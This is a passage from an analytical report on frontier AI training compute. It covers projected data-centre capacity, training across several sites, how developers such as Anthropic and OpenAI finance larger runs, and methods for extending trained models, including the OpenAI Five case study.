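| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 5.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.8 million | 9.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight | 2.0 million | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |
| November 2027 (projected) | Cedar Rapids | 2.3 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 5.8 × 10²⁷ |
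| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion | 4.1 million | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| May 2028 (projected) | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.5 million | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |

At the 3.7 million that Epoch AI projected for Hyperion in June, the same run would take 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic or 9.5 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit.

The largest increase left in the series is Hyperion's, at 1.8x. A developer with 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 could wait 14 months and get 2.8 times as many. If runs kept growing 4x to 5x a year, they would grow at least fivefold in that time. Hyperion would have 1.3 times the power of Colossus 2 and 2.1 times the compute per megawatt, so this step depends more on the arrival of new chips than on the construction of the site.

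Some of the remaining unevenness probably comes from Epoch AI's projection methods. It gives all nine later Fairwater buildings one opening date because it assumes an average build time of two years. Four of Goodnight's six buildings also share a date, which Epoch AI took partly from a permit for the last of them. Past sites have usually opened in stages, so these will probably fill up more gradually than the table suggests. Hyperion may be an exception. Meta had finished the roofs of two buildings by April 2026, and Epoch AI expects the new power stations to be in service that December, but Epoch AI still uses Meta's own date for the first phase, which is more than a year later.

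### Why a large site doesn't mean a large run

The table gives the compute each site could supply if one developer used all of it for a single run, which rarely happens. Epoch AI warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that operators can divide a site among several users or run many jobs there in parallel. xAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes programming software. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the site each one has, or how much of its share it uses for training.

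Colossus 1 is the only clear case of a new record site leading directly to a record run. xAI had tried to get capacity for Grok 3 from Oracle's cloud service, then decided to buy its own chips to save time. It opened the site in September 2024 and released Grok 3 five months later. The wait for a site therefore helps explain why that record came 14 months after the previous one and was nine times as large. But xAI was a new company with no other cluster of comparable size, so it couldn't have made an intermediate run while it waited, as established developers can.

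GPT-6 Astra, likely the largest training run so far, reportedly used about 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity in June 2026 and about half of OpenAI's capacity at Abilene before the autumn expansion. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that, if trends held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would require a tenfold increase over Astra in 14 months. Record runs have so far left most of the largest sites' capacity for other work, so they can grow for a while without waiting for new sites.

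How long depends on the sites each developer can use. The table compares the largest known site of four developers in November 2026 with the much larger site each expects next. Epoch AI partly inferred which sites to attribute to Google and OpenAI.

| Developer | Largest site now | Much larger site | Increase | Wait from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Pryor, 310,000 | Goodnight, 2.0 million | 6.5x | 11 months |
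| Meta | Prometheus, 770,000 | Hyperion, 4.1 million | 5.4x | 14 months |
| OpenAI | Abilene, 1.0 million | Fairwater Wisconsin, 4.5 million | 4.4x | 18 months |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, 820,000 | New Carlisle, 1.7 million | 2.1x | 16 months |

The increases for single developers are larger than those in the industry-wide series, but they are still less than tenfold, and some happen in stages. If Cedar Rapids belongs to Meta, as Epoch AI suspects, Meta would get 2.3 million H100-equivalents shortly before Hyperion opens. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2.

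If the number of chips in OpenAI's record runs grows 3.2x to 4.5x a year from Astra, one run will fill Abilene between August and December 2027. Fairwater Wisconsin is due in May 2028, so OpenAI might have to wait five to nine months for a bigger site, or release something smaller in the meantime. Abilene could fill up sooner. Its 1,019,000 H100-equivalents correspond to about 400,000 Blackwell chips, the number Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects the next run after Astra to use. The match may be a coincidence, and OpenAI would have to move everything else off the site to make room for that run. If it did, the next run could follow Astra within a year and use four times as many chips, but the one after that would have to wait for Wisconsin.

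### Training across several sites

A developer can avoid the wait by combining sites. Training across many chips has long been routine, so *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" only for runs that one organisation coordinates across physically distant pools of compute, and "decentralised" for runs in which several parties contribute compute.

The chips in a run have to combine their corrections to the model before they continue, and links between sites carry far less data than links within a site. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 16 trillion bits. Sending it would take 16 seconds over a connection that carries a trillion bits a second, or 0.16 seconds over one a hundred times faster. If the sites exchange corrections after every adjustment, the chips at both ends may sit idle during the transfer. Distance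 adds less delay, because light travels 1,000 kilometres through fibre in about five milliseconds.

Developers training a model across several sites can buy more fibre or exchange data less often. Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. In methods such as DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are merged. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report that such methods reduce communication between chips by a factor of a thousand or more.

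There is little evidence about large training runs across several sites. Transformer reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, but the number of sites and the distances between them are unknown. Kryś and colleagues also list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. Epoch AI, however, describes clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the scale of the largest runs. These accounts may be compatible, because Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one site, and some of the data centres used in these runs may have been that close together.

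Linking sites would make the jumps in capacity much smaller. Suppose OpenAI could use all of Abilene and both of Microsoft's Fairwater sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin, for one run. It would have had 2.2 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, more than twice Abilene's capacity alone, and 2.7 million in February 2027. When the remaining Wisconsin buildings opened in 2028, the total would rise to 6.3 million, a step of 2.4x, compared with 4.4x for a developer limited to single sites. This is the most that linking these sites could achieve, since Microsoft also uses the Fairwater sites and customers need some of the capacity at all three.

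Runs will probably outgrow single sites before 2030. Epoch AI projects that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by then, while the largest site it tracks, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2.3 gigawatts of IT power when complete. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. Once developers can train across many sites, the opening date of any one site matters much less, and the size of a run depends on how many chips a developer can afford in total.

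## Who pays for the next tenfold increase

A cluster ten times the size of the one that reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra would draw about three gigawatts and cost about $110 billion to build at current prices. If the developer waited two years and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the cost would fall to about $50 billion.

A developer can pay for a cluster out of revenue, sell shares, borrow, or rent a site that a cloud company builds. Anthropic does all four. The money arrives on a different timetable with each method, which affects how soon a larger run can happen.

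### Revenue

Developers earn revenue month by month, mostly after they release the model that generates it. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% above the second quarter (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). Growth of 47% a quarter compounds to 4.7x a year, enough to support compute spending that grows 4x a year. But Anthropic has told investors to expect slower growth, possibly much slower.

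Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter, so its revenue roughly covers the cost of running and developing its models, with nothing left over for a much larger run. A developer in that position can enlarge its runs only as fast as its revenue grows, unless it raises outside money.

OpenAI depends more on outside money. Its leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $36 billion for 2026. An unnamed source told Reuters in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that it projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The 2026 figures are all unaudited.

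### Shares

Selling shares raises a large sum at once, which the developer can spend at any time. Anthropic (2026) received about $91.6 billion from its stock market listing in November and sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it now has roughly $250 billion, before fees and any change since June. That would pay for six one-gigawatt sites outright. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that before the listing the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Lack of money is therefore unlikely to delay Anthropic's next large run.

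OpenAI had more trouble raising money in the autumn. It raised $122 billion in March, then sought at least $30 billion more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the company cut its target to at most $20 billion during a fall in AI stocks and had received about $11 billion by early November. OpenAI also postponed its listing, which Sam Altman attributed to concerns about AI safety. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) mentions experts who suspect the company feared how the market would value its losses.

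Investors' mood can change much faster than anyone can build a site. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. A month later, after a sharp fall in technology stocks, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers. Anthropic then sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A developer that needed a share sale to pay for a particular run could easily lose several months waiting for the right time to sell.

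Much of the money comes from companies that sell chips and computing power to the developers. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Amazon has also promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more if it meets certain conditions, and Google has tied a further $20 billion to performance targets.

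### Debt

Borrowing lets a developer use a cluster without first having the cash to buy it. In a deal described by Epoch AI, investors lent $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. If the payments cover the whole debt, Anthropic pays about $7 billion a year plus interest, instead of $34.5 billion at the start.

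Lenders worry that Anthropic has no long record of steady income. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, therefore agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt and demanded 8.5% on the part without backing, which is also repaid last. Five separate projects borrowed about $15.2 billion for the buildings, with Google backing the rent.

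Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, because lenders had committed nearly $50 billion to a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Hindustan Times reports that Broadcom has since announced a second deal, worth $63 billion.

The Information, writing about a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. Both views could be right, because lenders charge less when Broadcom or Google backs a deal, while a smaller cloud company without such a backer has to pay more or wait. This also affects developers, who rent from such companies. Anthropic warned in its filing that its suppliers depend on outside finance, and that contracted capacity could arrive late or not at all if that finance became unavailable.

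Debt also affects how developers use their chips. Lease payments are due every month whether or not the chips are in use, so a developer building up enough chips for a giant run has to use them in the meantime to serve customers or do experiments and smaller runs.

### The cloud companies' own spending

Cloud companies order chips and start buildings long before a developer uses them, so their decisions now affect how large a run can be in 2028. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four largest companies' combined spending plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying a Financial Times report, gives their free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending.

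| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195 billion to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over. Now they are borrowing and selling shares. These four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also quotes a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall $163 billion short of covering it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends the trend and gets a similar total of more than $1 trillion.

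Spending of $1,163 billion would be about 1.5 times Epoch AI's projection of $770 billion for 2026. Growth at that pace depends on lenders as well as on the cloud companies' profits. *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), from the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, reports that Oracle, OpenAI's supplier at Abilene, expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall. After that, Oracle wants to pay for growth with its own money. OpenAI will therefore get less new capacity around the end of the decade unless other suppliers make up the difference.

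### What OpenAI's plan implies

OpenAI expects to spend $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). The figure comes from an unaudited company presentation that the Financial Times saw. OpenAI had given investors a target of about $600 billion in February, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

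OpenAI forecasts $840 billion in revenue and $262 billion in non-compute costs over the five years from 2026, which would leave it $278 billion short after paying for compute. The $122 billion it raised in March could run out in 2028. OpenAI therefore has to raise more than $100 billion again after its current round, while its revenue grows nearly tenfold to $350 billion a year.

The total also suggests how fast OpenAI expects its compute spending to grow. If spending starts at the $50 billion committed for 2026, rises by the same factor each year, and totals $856 billion through 2030, that factor is about 1.65, compared with about 3 recently. OpenAI would then spend about $365 billion in 2030.

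Spending growth of 1.65x a year buys 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute each year, because chip performance per dollar is improving by 35 to 49% annually. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 31 to 35 months, unless OpenAI gave record runs a larger share of its compute. If OpenAI spent half of its 2030 bill on development and a tenth of that half on final runs, those runs would cost about $18 billion in total, slightly less than one $20 billion run.

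OpenAI may spend more in the early years than this smooth path implies, which would mean faster growth until about 2028 and slower growth after. Its plans also change quickly, since the target rose by more than 40% between February and July. Still, tenfold increases every year and a half until 2030 would require OpenAI to greatly exceed its budget or cut back on other work.

### Why investors prefer stages

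Edelman and Ho forecast longer lead times because investors want to see the result of one stage before they pay for the next. A hypothetical example shows how much this preference can be worth and when it fails.

Suppose a $30 billion run has an even chance of bringing in $75 billion and otherwise brings in nothing. The expected gain is

0.5 × 75 − 30 = $7.5 billion

Now suppose the developer first does a $3 billion pilot run that reveals whether the large run would succeed. It pays for the large run only if the pilot succeeds, so the expected gain is

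0.5 × (75 − 30) − 3 = $19.5 billion

The pilot costs $3 billion and avoids an expected $15 billion of waste, which is half the price of a failed run.

But a pilot takes time. If a rival uses the delay to take half the market, a successful large run brings in only $37.5 billion, and the expected gain falls to

0.5 × (37.5 − 30) − 3 = $0.75 billion

Going straight to the large run is then much better. With these numbers, skipping the pilot is better whenever the delay would reduce the return by more than 32%.

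| Assumption | Gain from going straight to the large run | Gain from a pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot reveals the outcome and causes no loss of sales | $7.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| The pilot is right only 80% of the time | $7.5 billion | $12 billion |
| The delay lets a rival halve the return | $7.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| The large run uses up only $6 billion of a $30 billion cluster | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |

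The earlier rows count the $30 billion as lost if the run fails, although the chips would still be useful. In the last row, a failure wastes only $6 billion, so the pilot saves exactly what it costs. Confidence in the method also weakens the case for a pilot. Even with no rival, a pilot would only break even if the $30 billion run had a 90% chance of success.

An investor in a data centre has a different reason for caution. The chips keep their value after a failed run only if someone still wants them, and a general loss of faith in AI would reduce both their value and the developer's revenue. It therefore makes more sense to release money in stages for construction than for training. This fits the financing of Anthropic's TPUs, for which lenders release roughly $2 billion at a time, in about 16 stages over little more than a year, as the chips arrive. Each payment depends on the delivery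 of equipment, which the lenders could sell if Anthropic stopped paying, rather than on the success of a new model.

Strong competition pushes developers to skip intermediate runs and take larger steps. A developer with no close rival has time to test each step first, so it can take smaller steps, though it may also wait longer between them. The example overstates the drawbacks of a pilot, however. A large site takes one to three years to build, and the developer can run a three-month pilot on its existing chips in the meantime. The pilot then causes no delay and produces a model the developer can sell. An intermediate record run is often a pilot of this kind, so competition probably removes fewer of them than the third row suggests.

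### How long developers can outgrow the chip supply

Anthropic and OpenAI can keep increasing their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows only while other users still have chips for them to take over. Josh You makes this argument in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), where he estimates that the two companies used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, while the world total grew about 3x. At those rates, two developers that started with a combined 20% would use 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five.

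After that, a developer's compute can grow no faster than total compute. If the total is to grow 4x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x to 1.49x, spending on chips and sites has to grow 2.7x to 3x a year, though You says only that it would have to more than double. Even doubling each year from his starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. He puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's economic output, so $8 trillion would be about 7%. He thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

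The researcher You doesn't expect growth in compute to stop. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving. If the world's compute has just tripled in a year, spending then stops growing, performance per dollar improves by 30% a year and no chips wear out, the stock grows 1.9x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third. The stock would take more than five years to grow tenfold. If developers kept the same share of the world's chips and used the same share of those for their largest training runs, those runs would take equally long to grow tenfold.

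Spending forecasts for 2027 are much closer to steady growth than to what You's 4x path requires. A 1.5x increase in spending buys only a little over twice as much computing power in new chips. The leading developers can grow faster for now by taking a larger share. Anthropic is still doing so, but OpenAI's long-range plan implies that its spending will grow barely faster than the cloud companies' spending. The room to do this may therefore last longer than in You's illustration, because OpenAI plans to slow down before that room runs out.

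### Customers and training compete for the same chips

The other use of a developer's chips is serving customers, who pay for tokens, the small fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In The Epoch Brief, Epoch AI reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world could supply grows 3x to 4x a year, while demand grows about 10x. They warn that the two figures are hard to compare directly.

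Demand can't keep outgrowing supply at that rate for long, because developers raise prices or limit use. There were signs of both in 2026. You reports that the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen about 30% by May, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes Anthropic's customers running into usage limits and outages. However, The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors in October that it had cut prices on its cheaper models and might cut them further. This suggests that OpenAI was not short of chips for those models.

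Serving more customers can delay a larger run by taking chips away from training. If inference grew from 50% to 70% of a developer's compute, the share left for development would fall to 30%. For a developer whose total compute triples each year, this would be a one-time delay of about six months in development.

Epoch AI found that OpenAI gave a smaller share of its compute to research and development in 2025 than in 2024. Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute spending on development in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Tom's Hardware's estimate for the first half of 2026 is no lower. Anthropic therefore seems to have protected its training while demand exceeded its supply, though it lost some sales by doing so.

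Customers also pay for future runs, and that effect may be stronger. Lenders finance Anthropic's sites based on what its customers pay. Amodei has said that a developer that buys capacity for 10x growth and gets 5x could go bankrupt. Fear of this limits how much capacity a developer orders in advance, and therefore the size of its runs two or three years later.

Customers use a model more at some hours than at others, so developers can train on the chips that are idle at quiet times. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. This works well for experiments and other jobs that can stop and restart. It is less practical for a record run that needs most of a site for months, because the developer has to turn away customers at peak times or reserve chips for training alone.

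### How many developers can still afford a record run

If runs cost tens of billions of dollars, fewer developers should be able to make one. The evidence for this so far is strongest among smaller companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The article considers whether a developer with a tenth of the compute can catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of their models. Richer companies can also invent and copy, so neither does much to help poorer ones catch up. Training on a leader's outputs may reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

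DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was close to raising $12 billion in October, according to Nairametrics. That would pay for little more than three months of Anthropic's compute at its current rate. DeepSeek's models have been unusually efficient, so it may still build very good ones with the money, but it could hardly pay for a record training run and the experiments that go with it.

Among the richest developers, compute is less concentrated. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are:

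| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Of the five developers, the one with the most compute had less than three times as much as xAI, which had the least. xAI still made the two largest training runs with a public estimate. A developer's total compute is therefore a poor guide to whether it will set a record, because the share it gives to one run matters as much.

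xAI has since become a landlord as well. According to You, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of its Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. This is the clearest sign of consolidation, because a developer that had the chips for record runs preferred, at least for part of them, to take a rival's rent.

xAI has not given up, however. It now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $86 billion on the stock market in June. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres, about three times its 2026 budget. That would be more than any of the four large cloud companies plans for 2026, and it seems doubtful that SpaceX could spend so much so quickly. Meta, meanwhile, is trying to raise up to $95 billion, and Google can use its own chips and its advertising profits.

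Five developers could therefore plausibly pay for a run costing $10 billion to $20 billion before 2030. The two that depend most on outside investors, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each raised more than $100 billion. Rising costs are more likely to keep newcomers out than to leave only one or two developers able to pay for the largest runs.

Suppliers also have reasons to keep more than one large developer in business. Amazon and Nvidia have both invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip maker or cloud company with several large customers can bargain better than one that depends on a single buyer, and if one developer fails, it can rent the capacity to another. While suppliers keep funding several developers, no developer can safely assume that rivals will wait while it tests a large increase in scale. But relying on the same suppliers for money exposes the developers to a shared risk. If lenders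 and shareholders turned against Amazon, Google and Microsoft at once, all but the richest developers would have to put off their next large run at about the same time.

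## Extending a trained model instead of starting a new one

A developer that has neither the money nor the site for a new record run can still put more compute into a model it already has, a little at a time, whenever chips are free. If this worked without limit, developers could replace giant runs with a steady stream of small additions, and rising costs would not have to make runs rarer or larger. There are four main ways to add compute to an existing model.

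| Method | What goes in | What stays | What it saves | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Tasks with checkable answers, and the model's own attempts | The base model | A new pretraining run | Too few good tasks, and uncertain benefit on work that is hard to check |
| Continued pretraining | New text and other data | Architecture and trained parameters | Relearning what the model already knows | Forgetting, and loss of the ability to learn |
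| Enlarging the network | Extra layers or units, then more training | The trained parameters | Up to 80% of the compute in small tests | No published test near the size of the largest models |
| Updating a deployed model | Corrections, recent facts, new tools | Almost everything, including size and running cost | Time | A change to one behaviour can damage others |

### More reinforcement learning on the same base model

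Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that DeepSeek had its base model V3 write about 2 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to turn it into the reasoning model R1. This took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, worth about $1 million, or a fifth of what V3's pretraining had cost. Nvidia used about 10²³ FLOP on reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1% of the compute used for the Llama model it started from, and got scores close to R1's. Microsoft used under 10²⁰ FLOP on reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning, less than a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining compute. Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on solutions written by R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, so they relied partly on training that DeepSeek and OpenAI had already paid for.

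Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. o1 did far better on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics without using much more training compute.

The method depends on a supply of difficult problems whose answers a computer or a person can check. Developers may struggle to find or write enough of them, and no one knows how well skills learned in mathematics and programming carry over to less clearly defined work.

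### Continued pretraining and the ability to learn

A model that keeps training on new data can forget what it knew. It can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) measured loss of plasticity in eight language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters.

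They trained each model for up to 48 cycles. Each cycle used 5 billion tokens of fresh text in each of eight languages, always in the same order: English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. After each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how fast its errors fell. They discarded the copy, so the original model never learned any Vietnamese.

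Practice on the other languages helped at first, especially in the larger models. The 314-million-parameter model eventually learned Vietnamese more than 1.5% better than it had after one cycle. Then every model began to get worse. The two smallest declined from the second cycle, and the 83-million model after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline starts:

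T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. A model twice as large can take only about 1.8 times as much training before the decline. By the formula, the decline begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. These figures fit earlier work by Springer and others, who found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, but saw no consistent effect in seven-billion-parameter models.

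Applying the formula to the largest models gives only a rough sense of scale, since a trillion parameters is over 3,000 times the largest size tested. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of 100 billion parameters would start to decline after about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what Google used to train Gemini Ultra. A trillion-parameter model would start to decline after about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's total. A few updates would not harm either model, but a developer that kept extending a small model for years could well reach that point.

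A new run has the same problem if it is long enough. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages, as in ordinary pretraining, the models they tested still declined. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it trained on one language at a time.

The researchers also looked inside the networks for a warning sign of the decline. In one layer of the 53-million model, more than 95% of the units had become almost inactive. In other models, whole layers of the attention mechanism had stopped distinguishing relevant earlier text from the rest. No single measure matched the start of the decline in every model, so a developer can't yet rely on one measure to decide when to stop extending a model.

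One possible remedy is to reset part of the network. *FIRE* (2026) describes such a method and tests it on a language model that went through a second phase of pretraining. The longer the first phase had lasted, the worse the model did in the second, but the partial reset reduced the damage. Resetting the whole network worked poorly, and the reset model could not beat one that had continued training without a reset. When the second phase is short, the earlier training is worth keeping even if the network has lost some of its ability to learn.

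### Enlarging a trained network

A fixed architecture limits how much a developer can add to a model, but a developer can also make the network bigger and continue training. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, trained very small models for most of a run and enlarged them near the end. If the run has T steps and the model grows from N_small to N_large parameters at step τ, the compute is

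6 × B × (τ × N_small + (T − τ) × N_large)

where B is the number of tokens per step. In one test, Bu trained a single-layer model of 0.27 billion parameters for 80% of the steps, expanded it to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters, and trained it for the remaining 20%. By the formula, this takes 23% of the compute of training the large model throughout. The final error was within 0.2% of the full run's. A full-size model trained only for the shorter period did clearly worse, so the small model's learning had carried over.

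Bu added new layers to a trained model and filled them with copies of existing layers or with random numbers. Either choice causes a temporary jump in errors. Filling the new layers with zeros avoids the jump, because the network then behaves exactly as before, but the zeros can slow or block further learning.

A developer that owns a trained model could gain even more than the formula suggests, because it has already completed the small stage. Suppose it doubles the model's size for the last fifth of the steps. The new compute is a fifth of what a fresh run at the larger size would take. Both stages together take 60% of that amount, in line with earlier methods that made networks two to four times deeper with 55 to 70% of the usual compute.

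Nobody has shown that these savings hold at a trillion parameters. Bu's largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the training data were a modest collection of web text. Bu also enlarged each model before the final stretch of training, when the size of each adjustment shrinks towards zero. A finished base model has already gone through that stretch, so a developer who wanted to use this method would probably have to keep an earlier copy. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) notes that most research expands models during pretraining, with a large body of text, and that few researchers have tried expanding finished models with much less data.

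Developers can also use expansion to produce a range of models. *Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion* (2025) trains the smallest model first, then repeatedly enlarges it and continues training to produce each larger one, instead of training each from scratch. A developer that sells small, medium and large versions could then start its largest run yet from a smaller model that it needed to train anyway.

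### Updating a working model: OpenAI Five

Updating a model already in use could teach it recent facts, or a company's own software, without long explanations in every prompt. Developers rarely publish how they make such updates or what goes wrong. The best-measured example of extending one model over a long period is from 2019 and involves a video game.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers kept OpenAI Five, a model that played the video game Dota 2, in training from June 2018 to April 2019 while they changed the training code, the network and the game rules about every two weeks. They made more than twenty changes to the trained network, which they called "surgery", not counting many that failed. In August 2018 they doubled the width of the network's main layer, increasing the model from 44 million parameters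 to 157 million.

To add units to an ordinary layer, the team gave them random incoming connections and set their outgoing connections to zero. The new units therefore had no effect on the model's play until further training changed the outgoing connections. This doesn't work for the main layer, because its output feeds back into itself. There the team used random values small enough not to reduce the model's skill.

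Changes to the game could also make the model play worse. A script had decided when to pay to revive a dead character. When the team let the model decide instead, it made worse choices than the script, and the rest of its strategy adapted to games full of such mistakes. The team solved this by introducing each new feature in a few training games and gradually raising the share. It could not easily remove parts of the network, so it kept obsolete inputs and set them to constant values. One team member found that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero made the model win about 55% of games against the unaltered version.

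OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. The researchers then trained a new model, Rerun, from scratch, using the final network architecture, code and game version.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 months, with 180 days of actual training | 2 months |
| Compute | 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days (6.7 × 10²² FLOP) | 150 ± 5 petaFLOP/s-days (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) |
| Major surgeries | over 20 | none |
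| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

One argument for extending models is that retraining after each of the twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10, and about four times the compute if each retraining used as much as Rerun. Berner and colleagues call the 40 months a naive comparison, because in practice they would have made fewer changes. But extending the model let them switch to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG, which would have been impossible with a fresh run. They also always had a strong model on which to test the next idea.

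Supporters of fresh runs can point to Rerun's win rate and to its compute, which was a fifth of what OpenAI Five used. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it, while OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill. Something in OpenAI Five's long history was holding it back, though the comparison can't show what. It had spent its first two months with a much smaller network, had learned older versions of the game, and had gone through many experimental settings that Rerun skipped.

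Rerun took relatively little compute, partly because the team had learned what to train over the previous ten months. But starting fresh also caused problems. When the final set of game items was available from the start, the Divine Rapier could make the model's performance decline. The researchers suspect OpenAI Five avoided this because the item was introduced late in its training. This experience suggests that it is better to extend a model while its set-up is still changing, and to restart once the set-up has settled.

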